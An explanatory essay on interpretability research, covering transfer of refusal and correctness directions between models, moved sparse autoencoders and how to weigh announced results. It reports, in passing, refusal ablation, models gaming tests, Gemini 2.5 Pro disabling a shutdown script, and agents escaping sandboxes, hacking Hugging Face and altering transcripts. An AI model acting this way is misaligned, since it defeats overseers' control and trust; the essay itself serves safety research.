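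2. Fit a linear map from the source's activations to the target's. They used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.
3. Build the tool in the source from labelled examples and send it through the map.
4. Apply it in the target and compare it with a tool built there directly.

The three tools were a refusal direction, a correctness direction that scores the options in a multiple-choice question, and a probe for positive or negative sentiment in reviews. For the first two, the researchers report recovery:

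recovery = (effect of the carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of the target's own tool − effect of no tool)

Suppose the target model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 82% with its own refusal direction added, and 42% with the carried direction added instead. The carried direction raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points, compared with 80 for the model's own direction, so recovery is 40/80, or 50%.

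| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering recovered | Correctness gain recovered, ARC | Correctness gain recovered, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Those plus prompts of the tool's own kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Those plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Maths questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

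ARC is a set of school science questions, and a negative number means answers chosen with the carried tool were worse than the target's answers with no tool. The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal steering.

For refusal, adding only 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions also gave an average recovery of 102%. Recovery was at least 80% in 97% of 500 such runs, and 44% in the worst run. The average exceeds 100% partly because the researchers compared the tools at one steering strength per target. Over the full range of strengths, recovery with all the extra prompts was 95%.

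Model family and size made little difference to how well refusal directions transferred. A direction from Llama 3.2 1B steered Llama 3.1 70B with 101% recovery, and one from the 70B model steered the 1B model with 96%. Removing refusal by ablation worked less well at first (82% recovery with the extra prompts), because the researchers had transferred a single direction from one depth and removed it at every layer. When they transferred a separate direction for each layer, recovery rose to 101%, measured against the target's own layer-by-layer directions.

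Armstrong and colleagues take the refusal result as evidence that the models share a mechanism. I would put less weight on the 102% than they do, because a map fitted on both harmful and harmless requests already contains information about where each group lies in the target model.

The map will send the difference between the source's class averages to roughly the difference between the target's, which is the target's own refusal direction. This only requires the source to distinguish the two kinds of request, which even a list of word counts might do. The 54% from ordinary questions is lower, but it is better evidence that the two models are organised similarly, because those prompts gave the map little direct information about harmful requests.

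The correctness results are harder to dismiss, because the data used to fit the map included every answer option but no labels for the right one. The source model therefore had to represent correctness itself, and the target model had to represent it in a form that could be read out using the direction carried over from the source.

### Why coverage decides transfer

A map can learn only from differences that appear in its training prompts. If none of the prompts is harmful, the map has little information about where the target model represents harmfulness. Armstrong and colleagues define a score based on this limitation.

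Suppose the target's activation *y* is a linear function of the source's activation *x*, apart from noise:

*y* = *xA* + *b*

A perfect map would turn a source direction *δ* into *δA*. Ridge regression first shrinks *δ* and then applies *A*. Along each independent axis of variation in the source's activations, the shrinking factor is

*s* / (*s* + *λ*)

Here *s* is the total squared variation of the training prompts along that axis, and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. The factor is close to 1 where the prompts vary a lot and close to 0 where they hardly vary. The coverage score *c* is the length of *δ* after shrinking, divided by its length before.

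For example, a refusal direction might be (0.6, 0.8), where the first axis is the topic of a request and the second is its harmfulness. Ordinary questions vary widely in topic (*s* = 99) but barely in harmfulness (*s* = 0.25), so with *λ* = 1 the factors are 0.99 and 0.2. They shrink the direction to (0.594, 0.16), which is mostly about topic and has a coverage score of 0.62. If a few harmful requests raise *s* on the second axis to 19, the factor for that axis becomes 0.95. The direction is then (0.594, 0.76), close to the original, and the score is 0.96.

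The researchers prove that, with the noise averaged out, the angle *θ* between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin *θ* ≤ *κ* √(1 − *c*²)

*κ* is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For refusal, average coverage was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the full set of extra prompts. If *κ* were 1, the angle would be at most 28 and 6 degrees, respectively. If *κ* is large, the formula may not limit the angle at all.

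Refusal runs that scored at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs that scored below 0.8 recovered 4%. The prompts also have to match the format of the text the tool is used on. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the map recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC, because the correctness direction is used on questions followed by a possible answer and those prompts contained only questions.

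Coverage does not indicate which source model to use, since it had almost no correlation with recovery across pairs of models when the map was built from ordinary questions. To choose a source, the researchers replaced the target model's activations with mapped ones and measured how much the target's predictions changed. Picking the source that changed them least raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, while the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

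### Which failures coverage explains

Armstrong and colleagues had reported in an earlier paper that maps fail on new subjects. The best explanation is that the prompts used to fit the maps didn't cover those subjects. In the new study, maps fitted on one of nine domains explained 48% of the variance on new prompts from that domain, but on the other eight they did worse than guessing the domain's average activation. A single map fitted on all nine did almost as well in each domain as the map fitted on that domain alone. But a map fitted on eight domains still failed on the ninth, so a developer cannot assume that a broad collection of prompts covers everything.

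In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code and found a direction in each that separated misaligned from aligned activations. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the unwanted behaviour by 21 to 51 percentage points. Subtracting directions mapped from other models reduced it by up to 46 points, but random directions did about as well as the mapped ones. Coverage explains at most part of this negative result.

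Poor coverage could explain why the mapped directions were no better than random ones, but not why random directions had such a large effect. Any sufficiently large push may have disrupted the behaviour, in which case the size of the reduction is weak evidence of whether a direction transferred.

According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) found that steering across architectures succeeded for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and worked less well in smaller ones. Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest targets recovered 97% and 102% of refusal steering, so small size does not rule out transfer. Whether thin coverage caused Agarwal's failures is unknown. The source model's size did matter for correctness on ARC, because a small model that often cannot identify the right answer has less information to transfer. Directions from the two smallest sources recovered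 between −25% and 89%, while every larger source recovered at least 86%.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder

Model stitching runs the first layers of one model, maps the resulting activation into a second model, and finishes the computation there. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used it to link small and large models from the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They trained one map in each direction, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other.

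Stitching GPT-2 Small into GPT-2 Medium raised the prediction loss 11% above Medium's own, and stitching Gemma 2 2B into Gemma 2 9B raised it 39% above the 9B model's. The larger model's later layers evidently need information that the smaller model does not supply in a usable form.

The same maps can move an SAE. Let *P* and *p* turn a large-model activation into a small-model one, *Ph* + *p*, and let *Q* and *q* do the reverse. The large model's activation goes down through the first map, through the SAE, and back up through the second. All the added steps are linear apart from constants, so they fold into a new SAE:

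- The encoder weights *W* become *WP*, and the constants *c* become *Wp* + *c*.
- Each feature direction *d* becomes *Qd*, and the decoder constant *b* becomes *Qb* + *q*.

The moved SAE is a poor substitute for one trained on the large model. Its directions span at most as many dimensions as the small model has, which for Gemma 2 is 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584. It works better as a starting point for further training. On Pythia 160M, training an SAE to explain about 90% of the variance took 30% to 50% less computation when it started from an SAE moved from the 70M model, including the computation used to fit the maps. This comparison assumes that the small model's SAE has already been trained.

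Chen and colleagues also transferred probes and steering vectors between models. A probe from Pythia 70M was about as accurate on the 160M model's mapped activations as a probe trained on the 160M model itself. Vectors that change the language of a reply transferred well from Gemma 2 2B to 9B for some languages and poorly for others. These are relatively easy cases because the models in each pair came from the same family and were trained on the same data.

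### Matching layers and borrowing descriptions

A successor may also spread a computation over different layers. Many methods pair layers by relative depth, so layer 10 of 20 corresponds to layer 20 of 40. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a weighted mixture of source layers for each target layer, with weights that depend on the prompt, and tests this method on 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

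The mixtures mostly drew on a band of layers near the expected depth. For models of similar size, the mapped activation was closest to the correct prompt's activation 83% of the time, compared with 73% for pairing layers by depth. The gain was smaller for a practical tool, a probe for false answers to trivia questions. Its AUC was 0.66 to 0.69 when moved this way, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 for pairing by depth. Reconstructing whole activations better therefore doesn't necessarily make a particular probe much more useful.

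Maps can also let one model's natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe another model's features. The LessWrong post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* (2026) mapped 45 SAE features from Qwen2.5 7B into Gemma 3 27B and had Gemma's NLA describe them. These descriptions were more similar to the ones Qwen's own NLA gave for the same features than to the ones for other features. But Gemma's NLA described one feature for preparing food as a feature for preparing mushrooms, and a reader without the original description would have no reason to doubt this.

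Some transfer may even be possible between different kinds of generative model. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) reports that safety directions from language models reduced unsafe output from image and video generators, even though the researchers used only harmless data on the generators' side of the alignment.

### When is a map worth fitting?

A developer who still has the labelled prompts often doesn't need a map between the old model and its successor. The labels describe the text, so the developer can run the same prompts through the successor and train a new probe. For refusal, Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction built in the target model from 16 prompts of each kind recovered 97%, so carrying a direction over from another model did not reduce the labelling needed.

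A map is more useful when labels are missing or scarce, for example when someone has published a probe without its training data. On ARC, a carried correctness direction performed about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target, while a method that used only the target's unlabelled activations failed. A sentiment probe carried over using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built from 10 labelled reviews. A map adds little for a Jacobian lens, since anyone with the successor's weights can compute a new lens from unlabelled text.

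Fitting a map, like realignment after an update, requires activations from both models, which outsiders cannot get for a closed model. The strongest results also concern simple tools. Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAE features or circuits, and they used their correctness and sentiment tools only to read activations, not to steer the models. All 11 of their models came out in 2024, so no pair resembles a model and a successor released years later with a new architecture or training method.

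A successor might also solve the same problem in a different way, or represent a distinction that the old model lacked. The coverage score would not reveal either difference, because it depends almost entirely on the old model's activations. A developer still has to test a tool carried over from the old model on the successor.

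## How much weight should an announced breakthrough get?

Researchers usually announce a method before anyone has tried it on the next model. Others then take months or years to find out which parts of the result hold elsewhere. Until then, readers have to decide how much to believe, and AI companies which research to fund. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have narrowed their goals in response to how previously announced methods performed.

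### DeepMind's turn to measurable problems

In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The team was disappointed with the results of such ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) left reconstruction errors that showed no sign of going away, and models often compensated when researchers removed a component, which made causal experiments hard to interpret. Most tools also struggled with large models that use other software and write pages of reasoning during long tasks. Meanwhile, models had begun to recognise tests and game their grading, so researchers could study these problems directly instead of waiting for future systems.

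The team now tries to tie each project to a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that stands in for the real goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and invent new ones only if those fail. They aim to know within two weeks whether an exploratory project is working.

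The team's experience with SAEs explains much of this. The team spent much of 2024 on them and mostly measured how well they reconstructed activations, which taught it little about how useful they were. It learned more from practical tasks, such as the test in which ordinary probes beat probes built on SAE features.

Nanda and colleagues' main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising them. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The later blackmail experiment with the Jacobian lens (J-lens) gave a similar figure using a different method, but it covered only one scenario.

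Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its work. DeepMind's team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they clarified in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied.

Nanda and colleagues still describe ambitious work as one bet among several, and would judge it by the same practical tests. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead.

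### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's team described a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Its main aim had been to explain models fully by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more attention to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that reading a model's output may be becoming a weaker check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team investigating these incidents wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at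 the time.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is starting to base production monitors on such translations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of the update, the translations can already help find problems that reading outputs might miss. AI agents have also begun to locate the components behind some alignment problems.

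The two teams still work differently. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey prefers to follow his curiosity and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. They think this suits a team that is among the first to study each new Claude model, when much is left to find. Anthropic has not dropped its older tools. In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool".

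### The case for understanding the whole network

If Cammarata is right about neurons, fully understanding a network becomes much easier. Researchers could study its parts directly, with AI agents running the experiments, instead of first training a second network to untangle them. He trained versions of his improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. He calls the improved InceptionV1 the first non-trivial neural network he feels he mostly understands. That answers some of DeepMind's pessimism. But even if its neurons were readable, a model could still compensate when researchers remove one, and a week-long task with tools would be no simpler to follow.

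Other critics object to judging research by its near-term results. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the most important breakthroughs could not have passed such a test, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them. This is a fair point about the successes, but we remember Newton and forget the open-ended projects that led nowhere, so the argument doesn't help anyone choose between two open-ended projects now.

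A comment titled *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* raises a different worry, that only ambitious work could provide guarantees, such as certainty that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. Pragmatic work might just make existing safety strategies somewhat more effective. This is a good reason to want full understanding, but it doesn't show that anyone can reach it.

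In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that judging interpretability research by practical tests will distort it. Interpretability tools have overhead that competing methods don't, so only work that beats the baseline survives, whether or not it explains anything. Yogesh thinks natural language autoencoders (NLAs) fail at both, because they can invent what they describe and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description.

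That criticism is too harsh on NLAs, since one of them led Anthropic to faulty training data. Practical tests can also measure understanding, as when auditors try to find a hidden goal. But the general worry is reasonable, because if a model will state its hidden rule when asked, a tool that explains the rule correctly scores no better on such a test than one that explains nothing.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* uses a method called Predictive Concept Decoders, which compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts and trains a second model to answer questions about the first model's behaviour from that list. The method combines a measurable target, the accuracy of those answers, with an attempt to describe what the first model represents.

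### Five questions for four announcements

Whichever side a reader favours, the same five questions apply to any new result:

| Question | SAE features (2023–24) | NLAs (May 2026) | J-space (July 2026) | Readable neurons (October–November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models did researchers test? | A one-layer model, then Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, plus open models | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 | InceptionV1, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Kimi K3 |
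| What was the baseline? | Mainly the model's own neurons | SAEs and text search | The logit lens, the tuned lens and random directions | Random text, and the original InceptionV1 |
| Who repeated it? | Many groups, on many models | A later experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, which found mostly false claims | A tutorial on Gemma 3 4B, and Elie on several open models | inneratom-ai tested sparsity on 23 open models, with mixed results |
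| Did anyone try another model version? | Yes. Old SAEs often reconstructed well but used different features | A small test passed 45 features from Qwen to Gemma's NLA | Anthropic compared base and post-trained models | Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after fine-tuning |
| What practice changed? | Auditors use SAEs, but DeepMind gave them lower priority | Anthropic used them to audit Opus 4.6 before release | Mainly new research tools so far | Too early to tell |

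Only SAEs are old enough to have a long record on every question. The first results came out in 2023, but comparisons between training runs and with partly random SAEs didn't appear until 2025 and 2026.

For the question about other model versions, readers should check whether researchers reused the old tool or built a new one.

Changed practice is the hardest of the five to exaggerate, because other people have to find the tool worth using. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts.

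*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's own 51 pages. Yet the transcripts were not fully trustworthy, because METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR also could not query the main model involved.

Nearly three years after the first SAE announcement, investigators of a serious incident at a leading company apparently never looked at the model's activations. Anthropic did involve its interpretability team when it investigated its own incidents. The tools have changed practice more clearly at Anthropic, which developed many of them, than elsewhere.

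### How the J-space was received

Anthropic compared the J-space to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its systems. The company invited a commentary from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory and are well placed to judge whether the comparison is apt. But a commentary does not count as a replication, and it cannot establish that the J-lens reads a model correctly.

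The comparison also shaped coverage of the work. TechNews' *AI 會「反省」嗎？* ("Can AI reflect?", 2026), from Taiwan, presented the research as an attempt to cut open Claude's brain. In the interview behind the article, Lindsey justified the work more modestly, by its scientific value and its use in judging whether an AI is acting maliciously. 新浪网 warned readers not to conclude that models have the same structure of consciousness as humans.

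The J-space work needed other people to repeat the experiments on other models. A reader who took it as a claim about consciousness would have looked for the wrong evidence. Repeating the experiments soon became possible, as Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring the insides of models, announced a release with the J-lens on July 10, 2026. Work on open models then had mixed results. The lens recovered unspoken steps in Gemma, but Elie found only moderate agreement between the word directions of different models.

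By October 2026, researchers had found a flaw in the method and partly fixed it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in that month's *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute so much noise that they corrupt the lens's average. Suppose strengthening a representation raises a word's score by 1 at each of 99 positions but lowers it by 200 at one noisy position. The average change is (99 − 200)/100, or about −1, so the lens would get the sign wrong.

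The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also includes a correction from another follow-up, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. It still uses one matrix per layer, and it found intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original lens.

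The improvement should raise confidence in the general approach, because better averaging made the expected signal clearer. But it should lower confidence in conclusions that relied on a word being absent from the original readouts, since noise may have hidden the word. It is not an independent replication, because Lindsey also worked on the original J-lens. The team asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

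### Money and the neuron work

The claim that neurons are readable attracted commercial interest before other researchers had time to test it thoroughly. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused the summer's security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

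On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess the company's models and safeguards. The rules for these assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules seem necessary, since one of the assessors has discussed a sale to OpenAI. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, is among Goodfire's backers.

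OpenAI's interest is weak evidence that the neuron findings are correct. The company may know things that outsiders don't, but it may also want Goodfire's staff and software regardless of whether the findings hold up. A purchase can also make sense even if the buyer thinks it will probably fail. For example, a 10% chance of something worth $60 billion has an expected value of $6 billion, which would justify paying $5 billion.

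The money does give Goodfire a reason to present its results favourably. To his credit, Cammarata warns against relying on a single score for how clean a network is. He once removed the rough percentages, but put them back because early reviewers felt lost without a number. Those percentages are what readers are most likely to repeat, and they will probably leave out his caveats.

### Why a result can look better than it is

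Announcements highlight the clearest cases, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Readers would learn much more from a random sample of features.

A respectable measure can also make a method look better than it is. In a July comment, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out that putting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Most papers reported the loss on a linear scale, which hid this because the same increase matters far more when the loss is already low.

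If loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, a rough rule from early work on scaling, then a rise in loss from 4.5 to 5.0 is equivalent to dividing training compute by (5.0/4.5)²⁰, or about 8. For a rise from 1.5 to 2.0, the factor is (2.0/1.5)²⁰, or about 315. By the same rule, the Mistral chat SAE that "recovered 99% of the loss" made the model perform like one trained with roughly a third of the compute, which gives a very different impression from 99%. The exact factors depend on the rule, and Nanda replied to Bushnaq that the right scaling curve is hard to find.

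Findings about closed models are harder to check. Only Anthropic can rerun the experiments on Opus 4.6, so outsiders have to test the method on smaller models. When the results are bad, as with the false descriptions from the Qwen NLA, they cannot tell whether the method or the smaller model is at fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues helped by releasing their training code and finished NLAs for open models. In November, Neuronpedia put 8.6 million neurons from nine models online, so people can now look for counterexamples without a computing cluster.

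### Why early dismissals can be wrong

The neuron work is also a reason not to give up on an approach too early. In 2023, GPT-2's neurons scored poorly in a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, and many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong unit to study. He now finds most neurons in Qwen3-32B readable. The two results aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and measures, but the 2023 result clearly did not settle whether neurons are the right unit to study.

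Poor tools caused some of the early pessimism. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated jobs. On closer inspection, it was often detecting that the word "boat" would come next. The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the text before the neuron fired.

SAEs have a similar history on a smaller scale. They steered models poorly on AxBench, then did much better when Jørgensen and Hansen chose features with labels written by people. In each case, the first result reflected both the method and a weak way of describing what it found.

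Work that seems useless can also help in another part of the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier responds to and used it to build the best one of its time. The discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) later helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer. These are selected examples too, so they show that this happens but not how often.

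The danger is that researchers can blame any failure on bad tools. That explanation is credible when someone identifies the fault, fixes it, and improves the result on data they did not use to find the fix. Delisle and Tan's fix for unstable SAE features comes close to this standard.

### Goals with dates

Readers can also judge a research programme by its dated predictions. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That year is now less than a month away, and Anthropic's team does not trust its monitors as a primary line of defence. The company will almost certainly miss the goal if "by 2027" means the start of the year. If it means the end, the team still has time but would have to progress much faster than its latest update suggests.

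The bigger problem is that nobody could say for certain whether Anthropic had succeeded. Amodei did not define "most problems" or set a detection rate, and there is no complete list of a model's problems to compare against.

Anthropic has set better targets in other areas. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in February 2026 it set a goal to be able, by January 1, 2027, to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It expressed moderate confidence that it would succeed and promised a report comparing its internal work with the bounty programme. It then built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the target was specific enough for a reader to see what would have counted as failure.

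An interpretability goal could take the same form. For example, a company could promise that by a given date its tools will find 80% of the problems an outside group has planted in a model, raise false alarms on no more than 1% of clean models, and beat an auditor who can only chat with the model. Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, so the detection rate would be an upper limit for natural problems. This goal would still be far easier to judge than a goal of finding "most model problems".

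Goals with deadlines can also be dropped before anyone learns whether they would have been met. In July 2023, OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, with automated interpretability as part of the plan. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

### At announcement, at replication and at the next version

An announcement usually makes several claims that deserve different amounts of belief. If researchers intervened on the model and used random controls, a reader can be fairly confident that the effect is real in the model they tested. The claim that the method works on models in general needs much more evidence. An announcement offers almost no evidence that a finished tool will still work after the next model update.

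As a rough calculation, suppose a reader starts by giving a new method a 20% chance of working on most models, or odds of 1 to 4. The reader can update on the announcement by multiplying those odds by how much likelier it was if the method works on most models than if it works only in selected cases. Companies publish striking results in both situations, so a factor of 2 seems generous. The odds become 2 to 4, or a 33% chance.

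Suppose an independent group tests the method on an open model, with examples it did not select and controls that went through the same search. The test has an 80% chance of success if the method works in general and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Success multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability that the method works from 33% to 67%, while failure divides the odds by 4 and lowers the probability to 11%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a careful replication should often change a reader's estimate more than the original announcement does. If the same company repeats the work, or the new group tests only its own best examples, the result should change the odds by a factor closer to 1.

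Many replications support one part of a claim and undermine another. For example, inneratom-ai's tests should make a reader more confident that neurons are sparse, but less confident that anyone could understand a large model by examining its neurons one at a time.

A new model version can raise confidence in the method while lowering confidence in the old tool. If a newly built tool works on the new version but the old one fails, the method has passed another test, which in the example might raise confidence in it from 67% to about 85%.

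It would be easy to set up a test of whether the neuron descriptions still hold after an update. Goodfire could publish its descriptions of a few thousand randomly chosen neurons in a current open model. After the developer's next fine-tuned release, an outside group could measure how well those descriptions predict when the same neurons fire in the new version and what switching them off does.
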